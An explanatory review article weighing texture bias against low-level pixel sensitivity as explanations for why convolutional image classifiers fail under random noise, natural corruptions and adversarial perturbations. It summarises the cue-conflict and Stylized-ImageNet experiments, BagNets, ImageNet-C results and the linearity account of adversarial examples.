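# Texture bias and low-level sensitivity as explanations of why convolutional networks are vulnerable to noise

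## What convolutional networks get wrong under noise

A convolutional network is a neural network that processes an image by applying the same small filters at every position. Given a photograph, it returns a class, such as elephant, teapot or jeep. Such networks can match human accuracy on clean photographs, but often cannot when the image contains noise. Random grain that barely affects human accuracy can severely reduce a network's, and a faint pattern computed to mislead a network can make it label an elephant as a clock.

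Researchers disagree about why convolutional networks are vulnerable to noise. One explanation is that the networks rely on surface textures such as fur, which noise disrupts. The other is that their responses change too much under small pixel-level changes of any kind. The two explanations are hard to tell apart using ordinary photographs, because fine texture is among the first things that noise obscures.

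### From pixels to a class

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats.

Suppose a 3×3 filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Its weighted sum is 0 on a patch of even brightness, 3 on a vertical edge with black (0) to the left and white (1) to the right, and −3 on the reverse edge. Training sets such weights by adjusting them until the network classifies as many labelled photographs correctly as it can.

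A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the example filter now responds to only one of the two edges. Next, spatial pooling sums or averages the responses over neighbouring positions, which discards exact location. A common variant, max-pooling, keeps only the largest response. The network repeats these steps many times, and filters in later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. VGG-19, a widely used example, has sixteen convolutional layers, then two layers in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, then an output layer with one probability per class.

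Adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel of an even grey patch changes the example filter's output from 0 to random values. Because the filter has six weights of size 1, these values have a standard deviation of 0.1 × √6, or about 0.24. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so the positive ones no longer cancel out when averaged over many positions. The output still averages about 0.1, a faint signal of edges where the image has none. Later layers could learn to discount this signal, but only if training rewarded doing so.

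### Texture, shape and spatial frequency

Texture is the local, repeated pattern on a surface. A square cut from the middle of an elephant's flank still shows elephant skin, but not the animal's outline. Shape is the outline and the arrangement of parts. A black silhouette keeps shape but removes all texture.

Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image. A slow fade from light to dark sky is low frequency, and the hairs of a cat's coat are high frequency. In natural photographs, amplitude falls off roughly as one over the frequency, so fine detail is weak compared with the broad patches of light and dark. White noise, made of random values drawn independently for each pixel, has on average the same amplitude at every frequency. Adding more and more of it to a photograph therefore hides the fine detail long before the broad layout.

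Texture corresponds only roughly to high frequency, and shape to low frequency. A sharp outline also needs high frequencies, and the patches on a giraffe are a coarse texture. A network that fails when fine detail disappears may have lost a texture, the exact position of an edge, or a feature that has no name in human vision.

### Three different failures

White noise is the simplest case because it is unrelated to the image or the network. Natural corruptions such as snow, fog, motion blur or heavy compression aren't designed to fool the network either, but they have structure, and some of them remove fine detail, whereas white noise adds it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make a particular network err, and an image altered this way is called an adversarial example.

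*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) formally distinguishes average-case corruption robustness from worst-case adversarial robustness. For a classifier f and an image x with true class y, corruption robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c weighted by roughly how often they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y over all perturbations δ under a small size limit. To measure corruption robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, a test set that applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. Random pixel noise is among the 15, so the distinction between noise and corruption depends partly on how they are classified.

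The size limit for an adversarial perturbation is its budget, written ε. Size is usually measured with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) explains that under this norm no pixel may change by more than ε in either direction, and that ε is usually far smaller than the full brightness range of 0 to 255.

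Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a class they had chosen, and they found one for every image they tried on every network. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, even ones trained on different data.

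Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how much more damage worst-case distortions can do than random noise. Adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. On two of the networks, Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused no errors at all. These MNIST networks were not convolutional, so the figures illustrate the gap but don't measure it for convolutional networks. Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as low-probability pockets around an image, which random sampling rarely hits.

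A network can also improve on one kind of failure without improving on another. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial examples made a network considerably steadier under common perturbations, even though attackers had already bypassed it. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can be robust to random noise and remain open to attack. The failures can still be linked. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier that makes errors under, say, Gaussian noise will have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. But this links only the existence of the errors, and gives little indication of which cue the noise disturbed. An explanation of why white noise harms performance need not explain why blur does, or why an attack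 succeeds.

### People and networks in the same noise

The claim that networks are unusually fragile needs people as a yardstick. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, gave 20 people and eight convolutional networks the same task: assign 800 grey photographs to 16 categories of animals, vehicles and indoor objects. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The researchers mixed each photograph S with a noise image N according to

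T = w·S + (1 − w)·N

where w is the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio. At w = 1 the picture is clean and at w = 0 it is pure noise. The measure of robustness is the value of w at which accuracy reaches 50%, and lower is better.

The researchers used white noise and spatially correlated noise, which had the average frequency content of the photographs but scrambled positions, and looked like cloud. In white noise, people reached the threshold when the proportion of signal in the mixture was 0.255, and the networks when it was 0.535. In correlated noise, the thresholds were 0.315 for people and 0.446 for networks. People did better in both, but they found correlated noise harder than white noise, while the reverse was true for seven of the eight networks. The researchers did not match the two kinds of noise for contrast or power, so a difference between them within one group means little. The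 reversal between groups is more reliable, since both groups faced the same two kinds.

In the standard VGG-19, the disruption from independent noise grew from layer to layer. Jang and colleagues had not expected such vulnerability. Averaging over a block of 16 pixels cuts the standard deviation of this noise to a quarter while preserving the object's broad layout, and a network with pooling layers would seem well placed to exploit this. After the researchers retrained the network on a mixture of clean and noisy pictures, its later layers suppressed white noise instead of amplifying it, while the first few layers hardly changed. The retrained network had lower thresholds than all 20 people in both kinds of noise. Convolutional networks can evidently average noise away, but ordinary training on clean photographs does not lead them to do it. Training on only one kind of noise mainly helped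 with that kind, though white-noise training also helped with salt-and-pepper noise.

Comparing white noise with cloud-like noise gives little support to either explanation. White noise disrupts fine texture more, which fits the texture bias explanation, but it also consists of small, independent pixel changes that an oversensitive network would overreact to.

The gap between people and convolutional networks in noise may be smaller for faces than for objects, because recognising faces depends more on low spatial frequencies. Jeon, Parde and Tong (2024), in *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance*, showed people 80 pictures of each of ten celebrities in white noise, again for 200 milliseconds, and gave the same pictures to a version of AlexNet trained on faces. The thresholds were 0.17 for people and 0.25 for the network, compared with 0.26 and 0.5 for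 objects, which they quote from the earlier work. The gap was therefore 0.08 for faces, two thirds smaller than the 0.24 for objects. The exact figures deserve little weight, because this is a conference poster about a single network and choosing among ten faces is easier than choosing among sixteen categories. Still, such a large difference between tasks is hard to reconcile with the idea that every convolutional network is worse than people in noise by a fixed amount.

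Adversarial images also affect people, though far less. Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. When an attack could change each pixel by at most 2 to 16 brightness levels, participants favoured the version altered towards the named class by a few percentage points. Results differ for fooling images, which look like no familiar object but which a network classifies with confidence. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, asked people to pick the network's label for such images from four options. Participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong options were random, but only 28.5% when those options shared superficial features with the image, against a chance level of 25%.

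### How vulnerable current systems are

The eight networks in the object study date from 2012 to 2015, so their thresholds are out of date. The gap between machines and people has narrowed as models and training sets have grown, and Veerabadran and colleagues note that machines now outperform people on some forms of input noise.

In vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, the weakness has shifted from noise to spatial distortion. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters under 49 kinds of corruption. The models often coped well with severe noise and compression, but testing them only on noise would have overstated their robustness. Mild glass blur, which shuffles pixels over short distances, lowered scores on a visual benchmark by about 8 percentage points, and resampling and elastic distortion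 lowered them by up to 34.

Adversarial perturbations still cause many errors in networks trained to resist them. The main defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from correctly labelled adversarial examples made against it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the 30 ImageNet models of this kind on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entry dates from 2024. At ε = 4/255, or four brightness levels out of 255, their average accuracy under attack is 46.69%. The best model scores 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on clean images. On average, the adversarially trained models score 8.5 points lower on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture.

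Transformers, which relate distant parts of an image through a mechanism called attention, share this weakness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared two hardened convolutional networks with two hardened transformers. The stronger convolutional network kept 60.1% accuracy under attack and the stronger transformer 62.3%. The researchers then generated images on which pairs of these models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model predicted individual choices at about chance on the images made to expose its errors, while the majority view of other people predicted them about 86% of the time. Selecting images this way biases the test against the models, but 17 hardened models not used to make the images still agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement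 between people.

The evidence is patchier for vision-language models under attack. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that targeted attacks succeed about 2% of the time on one small open model and more than 45% of the time on another. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows cases in which the larger commercial models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 describe an altered photograph of a pizza as elephants.

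### Two explanations and a task that separates them

According to the texture-bias explanation, convolutional networks are vulnerable to noise because they rely on texture, which noise disturbs. Its main support comes from the cue-conflict test, which uses images with the shape of one class and the texture of another. According to the low-level sensitivity explanation, the networks are vulnerable because small pixel-level changes alter their responses too much, whatever cue the networks use. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented an early version, arguing that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples primarily because they respond to their input in a largely linear way.

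Photographs contain texture, shape and fine detail, so a network's failure on noisy photographs rarely shows whether texture bias or low-level sensitivity is the cause. Suppose a network learns a task whose images have no texture, only a few lit pixels on a dark background, and the answer depends on where those pixels are. If vulnerability comes from reliance on texture, this network should be about as robust to noise as the task permits. If it comes from oversized responses to small changes, the network can be as fragile as one trained on photographs, provided that the task rewards responding very differently to slightly different images.

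## The texture-bias explanation

The texture-bias explanation started from a puzzle about noise. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three convolutional networks under twelve kinds of image degradation, and people did better under nearly all of them. Networks that the researchers trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion, yet still did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to white noise, or the other way round. (Jang and colleagues later found some transfer from white noise to salt-and-pepper noise.)

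The group then asked which property of an image changes most under a little noise, and settled on texture, lead author Robert Geirhos said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. He said a bit of noise distorts local structure "super fast", while the shape of the object stays more or less intact.

In its strongest form, the explanation has four steps:

1. Local texture alone is enough to classify many photographs correctly.
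2. Training rewards correct labels, however the network arrives at them, so a network that can get them from texture settles on texture.
3. A small amount of noise alters texture much more than outline.
4. The network therefore fails on noisy photographs that people, who go by shape, still recognise.

Noise should obscure texture more than outlines, as a made-up example shows. Suppose neighbouring hairs in a cat's coat differ in brightness by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cat differs from the wall behind it by 0.3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is twice the difference between hairs but only a third of the difference at the outline. Averaging over blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to 0.025 and makes the outline clearer, but it also blends the hairs together.

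This reasoning is incomplete because texture repeats. A network could in principle pool evidence over the cat's whole flank and recover a pattern that noise hides at any one spot. Whether trained networks do this is an empirical question.

### How much small patches reveal

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested whether local evidence is enough by building networks that have nothing else to go on. Their BagNets modify ResNet-50, a common network with fifty layers, by replacing most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. Each output of the last convolutional layer then depends on a small square patch of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every patch for every class and takes the average:

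score of class c = (1/N) · Σₚ w_c · f(p)

Here f(p) is a list of 2,048 numbers that the network computes from patch p, w_c is the list of weights for class c, and N is the number of patches. This sum does not depend on where each patch lies. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

ImageNet photographs enter the network at 224×224 pixels, so a 17×17 patch covers about 0.6% of the picture. With patches of that size, the network's five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 80.5% of photographs, which matches AlexNet. With 33×33 patches, the figure rose to 87.6%. VGG-16, which is not restricted to small patches, reaches 90.1%.

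This is strong evidence that small local features suffice for ImageNet, but those features include more than texture. The BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They identified flamingos by their beaks. A beak is a small shape, so a network that relies on it has a local bias but not a texture bias in the strict sense.

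Showing that a task can be solved from patches also doesn't prove that ordinary networks solve it that way, so Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of patch-based classification in standard networks. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves local texture statistics but destroys the global layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. They also masked patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the evidence lost by masking each patch separately adds up exactly to the evidence lost by masking them all together, provided the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, the two amounts were nearly equal once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart.

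The resemblance was weaker in deeper, more accurate networks. Those such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 combined distant parts of the image more, and removing small patches affected them less. The scrambling algorithm did not work on these architectures at all. It suits VGG-16 unusually well because it nearly preserves that network's own feature counts. Brendel and Bethge therefore claim only that many networks follow a patch-counting strategy "at least in part".

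One possible reason networks come to rely on texture is that, when texture is enough to get the labels right, training does little to make them learn much else. Shape is not harder for them to learn. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, and the networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Randomly cropping the training photographs, a routine step, increased texture bias, plausibly because a crop often cuts off an object's outline and leaves its surface. Colour distortion, noise and blur reduced the bias substantially. The second step of the explanation therefore holds for standard training on ImageNet, but not necessarily for convolutional networks in general.

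### The cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the cue-conflict test, which provides the main evidence that networks prefer texture. The researchers began with simpler tests. People and four networks recognised almost all the objects in ordinary photographs, whether in colour or grey. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the objects, and the gap was wider on line drawings of the edges. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they may have failed on drawings because drawings were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore wanted images that kept natural surfaces but had conflicting shape and texture.

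The researchers used 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, bottle, clock and airplane. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds to represent shape, ten per category, and 48 images to represent texture, three per category. The animal textures were images filled with skin or fur. Manufactured objects have no comparable surface, so their textures were images of many copies side by side, such as a frame full of bottles. The researchers kept only images that all four networks classified correctly, because they could not test whether a network prefers a texture that it fails to recognise on its own.

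They then merged the two sets by style transfer, which redraws one image with the local patterns of another. The program adjusts an image's pixels step by step, keeping the arrangement of parts close to that in the object photograph while matching the statistics of small-scale features to the texture image. They made five merged images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in all. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

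In each trial, participants saw the image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a 200-millisecond noise mask meant to limit further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture, and participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The study comprised nine experiments, with 97 participants and 48,560 trials. The main cue-conflict test involved ten of those participants and 12,800 of the trials.

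The measure is the share of shape decisions:

shape share = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

This calculation excludes answers that match neither cue. There were many of these, because style transfer between randomly chosen images often produced pictures that neither people nor networks could recognise. AlexNet's remaining answers split almost evenly between texture and shape, while VGG-16's match texture almost five times as often as shape.

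The clearest example is an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, which the researchers made from two photographs. ResNet-50 classified the photograph of the cat as tabby cat (71.1%), grey fox (17.3%) or Siamese cat (3.3%), and the close-up of elephant skin as Indian elephant (81.4%), indri (a kind of lemur, 10.3%) or black swan (8.2%). The combined image keeps the cat's ears, face and pose, and people call it a cat. ResNet-50 classified it as Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (26.4%) or black swan (9.6%). These are the same three classes, in the same order, as for the skin alone, and they leave about 0.1% for the other 997 classes, including every breed of cat. The cat's outline somewhat lowered the probability of Indian elephant without noticeably raising that of any cat.

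Several controls support the result. When the researchers told a new group to ignore texture, its members answered almost exactly as people had under neutral instructions. Another group, told to ignore shape and report the texture, still chose shape in a substantial share of cases, so the human preference does not come just from how people read the instructions. Larger and smaller networks (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and SqueezeNet) also favoured texture, as did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. The preference was weaker when the researchers filled an object's silhouette with a texture instead of using style transfer. They consider those images much harder to interpret because shape and texture are less cleanly separated. Researchers still debate the test's reliability, for example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026).

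Even taken at face value, the test measures only which cue a network follows when two cues conflict. Its images contain no noise, so to connect that preference to robustness, Geirhos and colleagues had to change the preference and measure whether robustness changed too.

### Taking texture away in training

They did this by building Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has lost its original texture. They used a fast style-transfer method to repaint each photograph once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and left the labels unchanged. One photograph of a lemur might take on the brushwork of a landscape and the next that of a portrait, so texture no longer helps predict the class, while the overall shape mostly survives. They used a different style-transfer method for the cue-conflict images, which guards against a network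 doing well on that test merely by learning the quirks of one algorithm.

BagNets were used to check whether the repainting worked. The figures below give the share of images for which the correct class was among a network's top five guesses. Each network was trained and tested on the same collection.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33×33 patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
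| BagNet, 17×17 patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9×9 patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The networks restricted to small patches lost far more accuracy than the one that could use the whole image. Some local cues survived, since the BagNet with 33×33 patches still reached 48.9% top-5 accuracy, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among a thousand classes.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's share of shape decisions from 22% to 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, and Geirhos and colleagues attribute the usual texture bias to the training data. The network also reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs without fine-tuning on them, although its training had started from ImageNet weights. A network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised ones.

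The researchers then distorted photographs by increasing amounts, using uniform noise, altered contrast, filters that removed coarse or fine detail, and several other manipulations. The shape-trained network was a few points less accurate than the standard network on clean images, but it outperformed the standard network under every distortion except blurring and came close to human robustness. It had not trained on any of these distortions.

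ImageNet-C gives more detail. Its corruption error is a network's total error over the five severities as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. The three networks below are ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs, one on stylised images, and one on both.

| Corruption | Photographs | Stylised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| Shot noise | 81.6 | 73.3 | 66.8 |
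| Impulse noise | 82.6 | 72.1 | 68.1 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
| Glass blur | 88.6 | 85.0 | 81.9 |
| Motion blur | 78.0 | 79.7 | 69.4 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 |
| Snow | 77.8 | 71.8 | 68.0 |
| Frost | 74.8 | 74.4 | 70.6 |
| Fog | 66.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| Contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8 | 81.1 | 78.2 |
| Pixelation | 76.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
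| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 |
| **Mean** | **76.7** | **77.3** | **69.3** |

The three noise rows are the best evidence for the texture-bias explanation. As the explanation predicts, training a network on images without informative textures improved its results by 8 to 11 points on each type of noise, even though it had never trained on noise and did worse on clean photographs.

Averaged over all 15 corruptions in the table, though, the network retrained on stylised images did slightly worse than the standard one. Part of the reason is that its top choice was correct for only 60.2% of clean photographs, against 76.1% for the standard network, and corruption error includes mistakes a network would also make on clean images. This probably accounts for much of the 22-point loss on brightness, a mild corruption. The result for blur is harder to explain. Defocusing an image removes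 fine detail but leaves its broad layout, so a network that relies on global shape should cope well, yet its error was 14 points higher than the standard network's. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much high-frequency detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. If so, its use of shape still depended on fine detail.

The network trained on both collections was the most robust overall. It beat the standard network on 13 of the 15 corruptions and did slightly worse on zoom blur and brightness. Half of its training images had their textures intact, so a lack of useful texture cannot fully explain its robustness. Further training on ordinary photographs alone raised its clean accuracy to 76.7%, just above the standard network's. It also raised its mean corruption error from 69.3 to 73.8, which erased more than half of the gain in robustness.

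Besides removing texture, repainting exposes the network to a very wide variety of surfaces. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) attribute the gains to this variety and consider shape bias a by-product.

### Photographs that fool networks unaided

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) looked for the effects of texture bias in unaltered photographs. They argue that cue-conflict images contain an overwhelming amount of hand-chosen texture, so they used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs selected because ImageNet networks confidently misclassify them. Such photographs are called natural adversarial examples. Hoak and colleagues had noticed that the ones a network assigned to the same wrong class often had similar-looking surfaces. For instance, several unrelated objects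 that ResNet-50 labelled "honeycomb" had similar patterns.

To measure this, they fed a network 362,880 synthetic images of 56 textures, such as "grid", "hairy" and "waffled", and recorded which of the 1,000 object classes it chose for each. From these counts they computed a texture association value for every pair of texture and object:

TAV = PT · (1 − TH) · PO · (1 − OH)

PT is the share of images of the texture that the network assigns to the object. PO is the share of images assigned to the object that have the texture. TH and OH are entropies. TH grows as the network spreads images of the texture over more objects, and OH grows as the images assigned to the object are spread over more textures. The value is high when the texture and object occur together almost exclusively, as with "waffled" and waffle iron.

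Hoak and colleagues then identified the texture in each real photograph by comparing the network's output probabilities with each texture's row of association values and choosing the texture whose row was most similar. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy was up to about 66 percentage points higher when an image had its class's most common texture than when it had another. On ImageNet-A, more than 90% of photographs had a texture other than the most common one for their true class. In up to 60% of photographs, the texture matched the network's wrong prediction rather than the true class. Seven other networks gave very similar results, and Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains why natural adversarial examples exist.

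That conclusion is stronger than the method supports, because the method infers the texture from the same outputs that contain the error. If a network mistakes a lizard for a honeycomb, its output will resemble its output for honeycomb-like textures. The method will then identify such a texture whether or not the lizard's surface caused the error, so some mismatches are inevitable. The 90% figure also needs a baseline. If all 56 textures were equally common, one picked at random would differ from the expected texture about 98% of the time.

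A test with human raters partly supports the method. Ten graduate students chose which of four textures best fit each photograph from the ordinary ImageNet set, and they agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Agreement exceeded 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but fell to 13% for "cobwebbed". So the method often detects a texture that is really there, but the test did not cover ImageNet-A, which the main result is based on.

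Evidence from a wider range of networks counts against texture bias as the cause of errors on ImageNet-A. If it were the cause, the least texture-biased models should do best on that set. Gavrikov (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization*, compared biases and performance across 48 models and found that only strongly texture-biased models improved significantly on it, although the most biased model was not the best. This correlation cannot rule out that texture causes many individual errors, since the models also differ in other respects.

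The photographs in ImageNet-A are unmodified, with no added noise, and the errors occur on clearly visible surfaces. The texture-bias explanation requires that networks use texture in ordinary scenes, and the results of Hoak and colleagues bear on that. They do not show whether noise causes errors by disturbing texture.

### From random noise to adversarial perturbations

Geirhos and colleagues, who proposed the texture-bias explanation, applied it to random noise and natural corruptions but did not claim to have explained adversarial examples. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same group, treated networks' fragility under adversarial attack as already known and reported their weakness under random perturbations as an additional finding. In their argument for texture bias, the researchers said that noise easily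 distorts texture while shape stays fairly stable, and gave rain and snow as examples. They offered reliance on shape as a simple reason why humans are robust to distortions. According to Quanta Magazine, their shape-trained networks still failed under heavy noise or particular pixel changes.

Other researchers extended the explanation to adversarial examples, mostly in cautious terms. *HAD-GAN* (September 2019), a paper on defending networks against attack, stated that no research had yet linked adversarial examples to the difference between how humans and machines use texture. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (November 2019) suggested that attacks might work through texture. It cited an adversarial photograph of a panda that a network labelled a monkey. The altered patch of skin, viewed alone, looked like a monkey's face. Hermann and colleagues wrote that texture bias "may be related"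 to adversarial vulnerability. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) described a close relationship between texture bias and a lack of robustness in general, while noting that nobody had yet examined different kinds of non-robustness within a single model.

Part of the case for linking texture bias to adversarial vulnerability is that adversarial training makes networks less texture-biased. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) set out to explain this pattern for ImageNet in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. But adversarial training targets robustness directly, so the accompanying drop in texture bias does not show that reducing texture bias in another way would protect a network from attack.

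Extending the texture-bias explanation to adversarial perturbations also requires a different mechanism. Random noise is supposed to cause errors by hiding the true texture, but an adversarial perturbation of four brightness levels hides almost none of it, and fur still looks like fur. For texture bias to be responsible, the perturbation would have to add faint traces of another class's texture, and the network would have to give those traces more weight than the true texture, which is still plainly visible. The panda example is consistent with this mechanism, but it is equally consistent with low-level sensitivity.

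Later papers often drop these distinctions. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, attributes severe performance losses in convolutional networks to texture bias. The paper presents a modified ResNet-50 that reduces texture bias from 55.11% to 29.73% and keeps more of its shape accuracy under stronger perturbations. As with Stylized-ImageNet, it is hard to tell whether the lower texture bias caused that robustness or only accompanied it.

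## The low-level sensitivity explanation

According to the low-level sensitivity explanation, a network can be vulnerable to noise whatever cue it relies on. A network computes each class score from thousands of pixel values through layers of weighted sums. If a perturbation changes every pixel too slightly to see, but most of the changes push the score in the same direction, their combined effect can be large. This can happen whether the weights detect an outline, a position or a texture such as fur. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on clean images and does not penalise strong responses to tiny changes, so it does little to prevent them.

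Researchers who take this view disagree about what causes the excess sensitivity. Some attribute it to the large number of inputs, some to the convolutional design, and some to the training images.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started with the simplest classifier, which multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Suppose a perturbation may change each pixel by at most ε in either direction. An attacker who knows the weights gets the most from this budget by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so

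largest possible shift = ε · Σ|wᵢ|

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by ε. The contributions mostly cancel out. Their total is zero on average, with a standard deviation of

typical random shift = ε · √(Σwᵢ²)

If all n weights have the same size m, the largest shift is εmn and the typical random shift is εm√n, so the attacker's shift is √n times larger. A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, so the ratio is about 388. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the attacker moves the score by 5.9 and noise with random signs typically moves it by 0.015, although both change every input by one brightness level. The ratio is lower when the weights differ in size, and is about 310 if they follow a Gaussian distribution.

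This could be why a classifier copes with heavy random noise but fails under a much fainter adversarial perturbation, as Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST. The derivation does not depend on what the weights detect. Goodfellow and colleagues add that an ordinary digital image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should ignore such changes. A linear classifier cannot ignore them, because its response is proportional to the change.

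Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small changes across many pixels to fool them. Designers choose units such as the ReLU partly because nearly linear functions are easy to train. To test the idea, the researchers invented the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the network's training loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method takes a single step, so it should work well only if the network behaves roughly linearly over that distance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of images at ε = 0.1, and the network assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

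In a control experiment on MNIST, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the fast-gradient examples. Adding a random +ε or −ε to each pixel during training reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, whereas adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise of this kind is far from the worst case because it almost never lines up with the weights, so training on it provides few difficult examples.

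### Where the linear account falls short

The derivation wrongly assumes that weights stay the same size as images grow. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that standard practice gives a unit with d inputs initial weights of about 1/√d, so that the spread of its output doesn't depend on d. The worst-case shift then grows as ε√d, not εd. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples the number of inputs but only doubles the shift.

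Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this growth for most standard architectures at initialisation. A network at that stage has random weights and has not learned any cue, so reliance on texture cannot explain its sensitivity. This result directly supports the low-level explanation, although the networks used in practice are trained. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, and faded only when they added a strong penalty on sensitivity. They also found that sensitivity rose sharply with the last few points of test accuracy.

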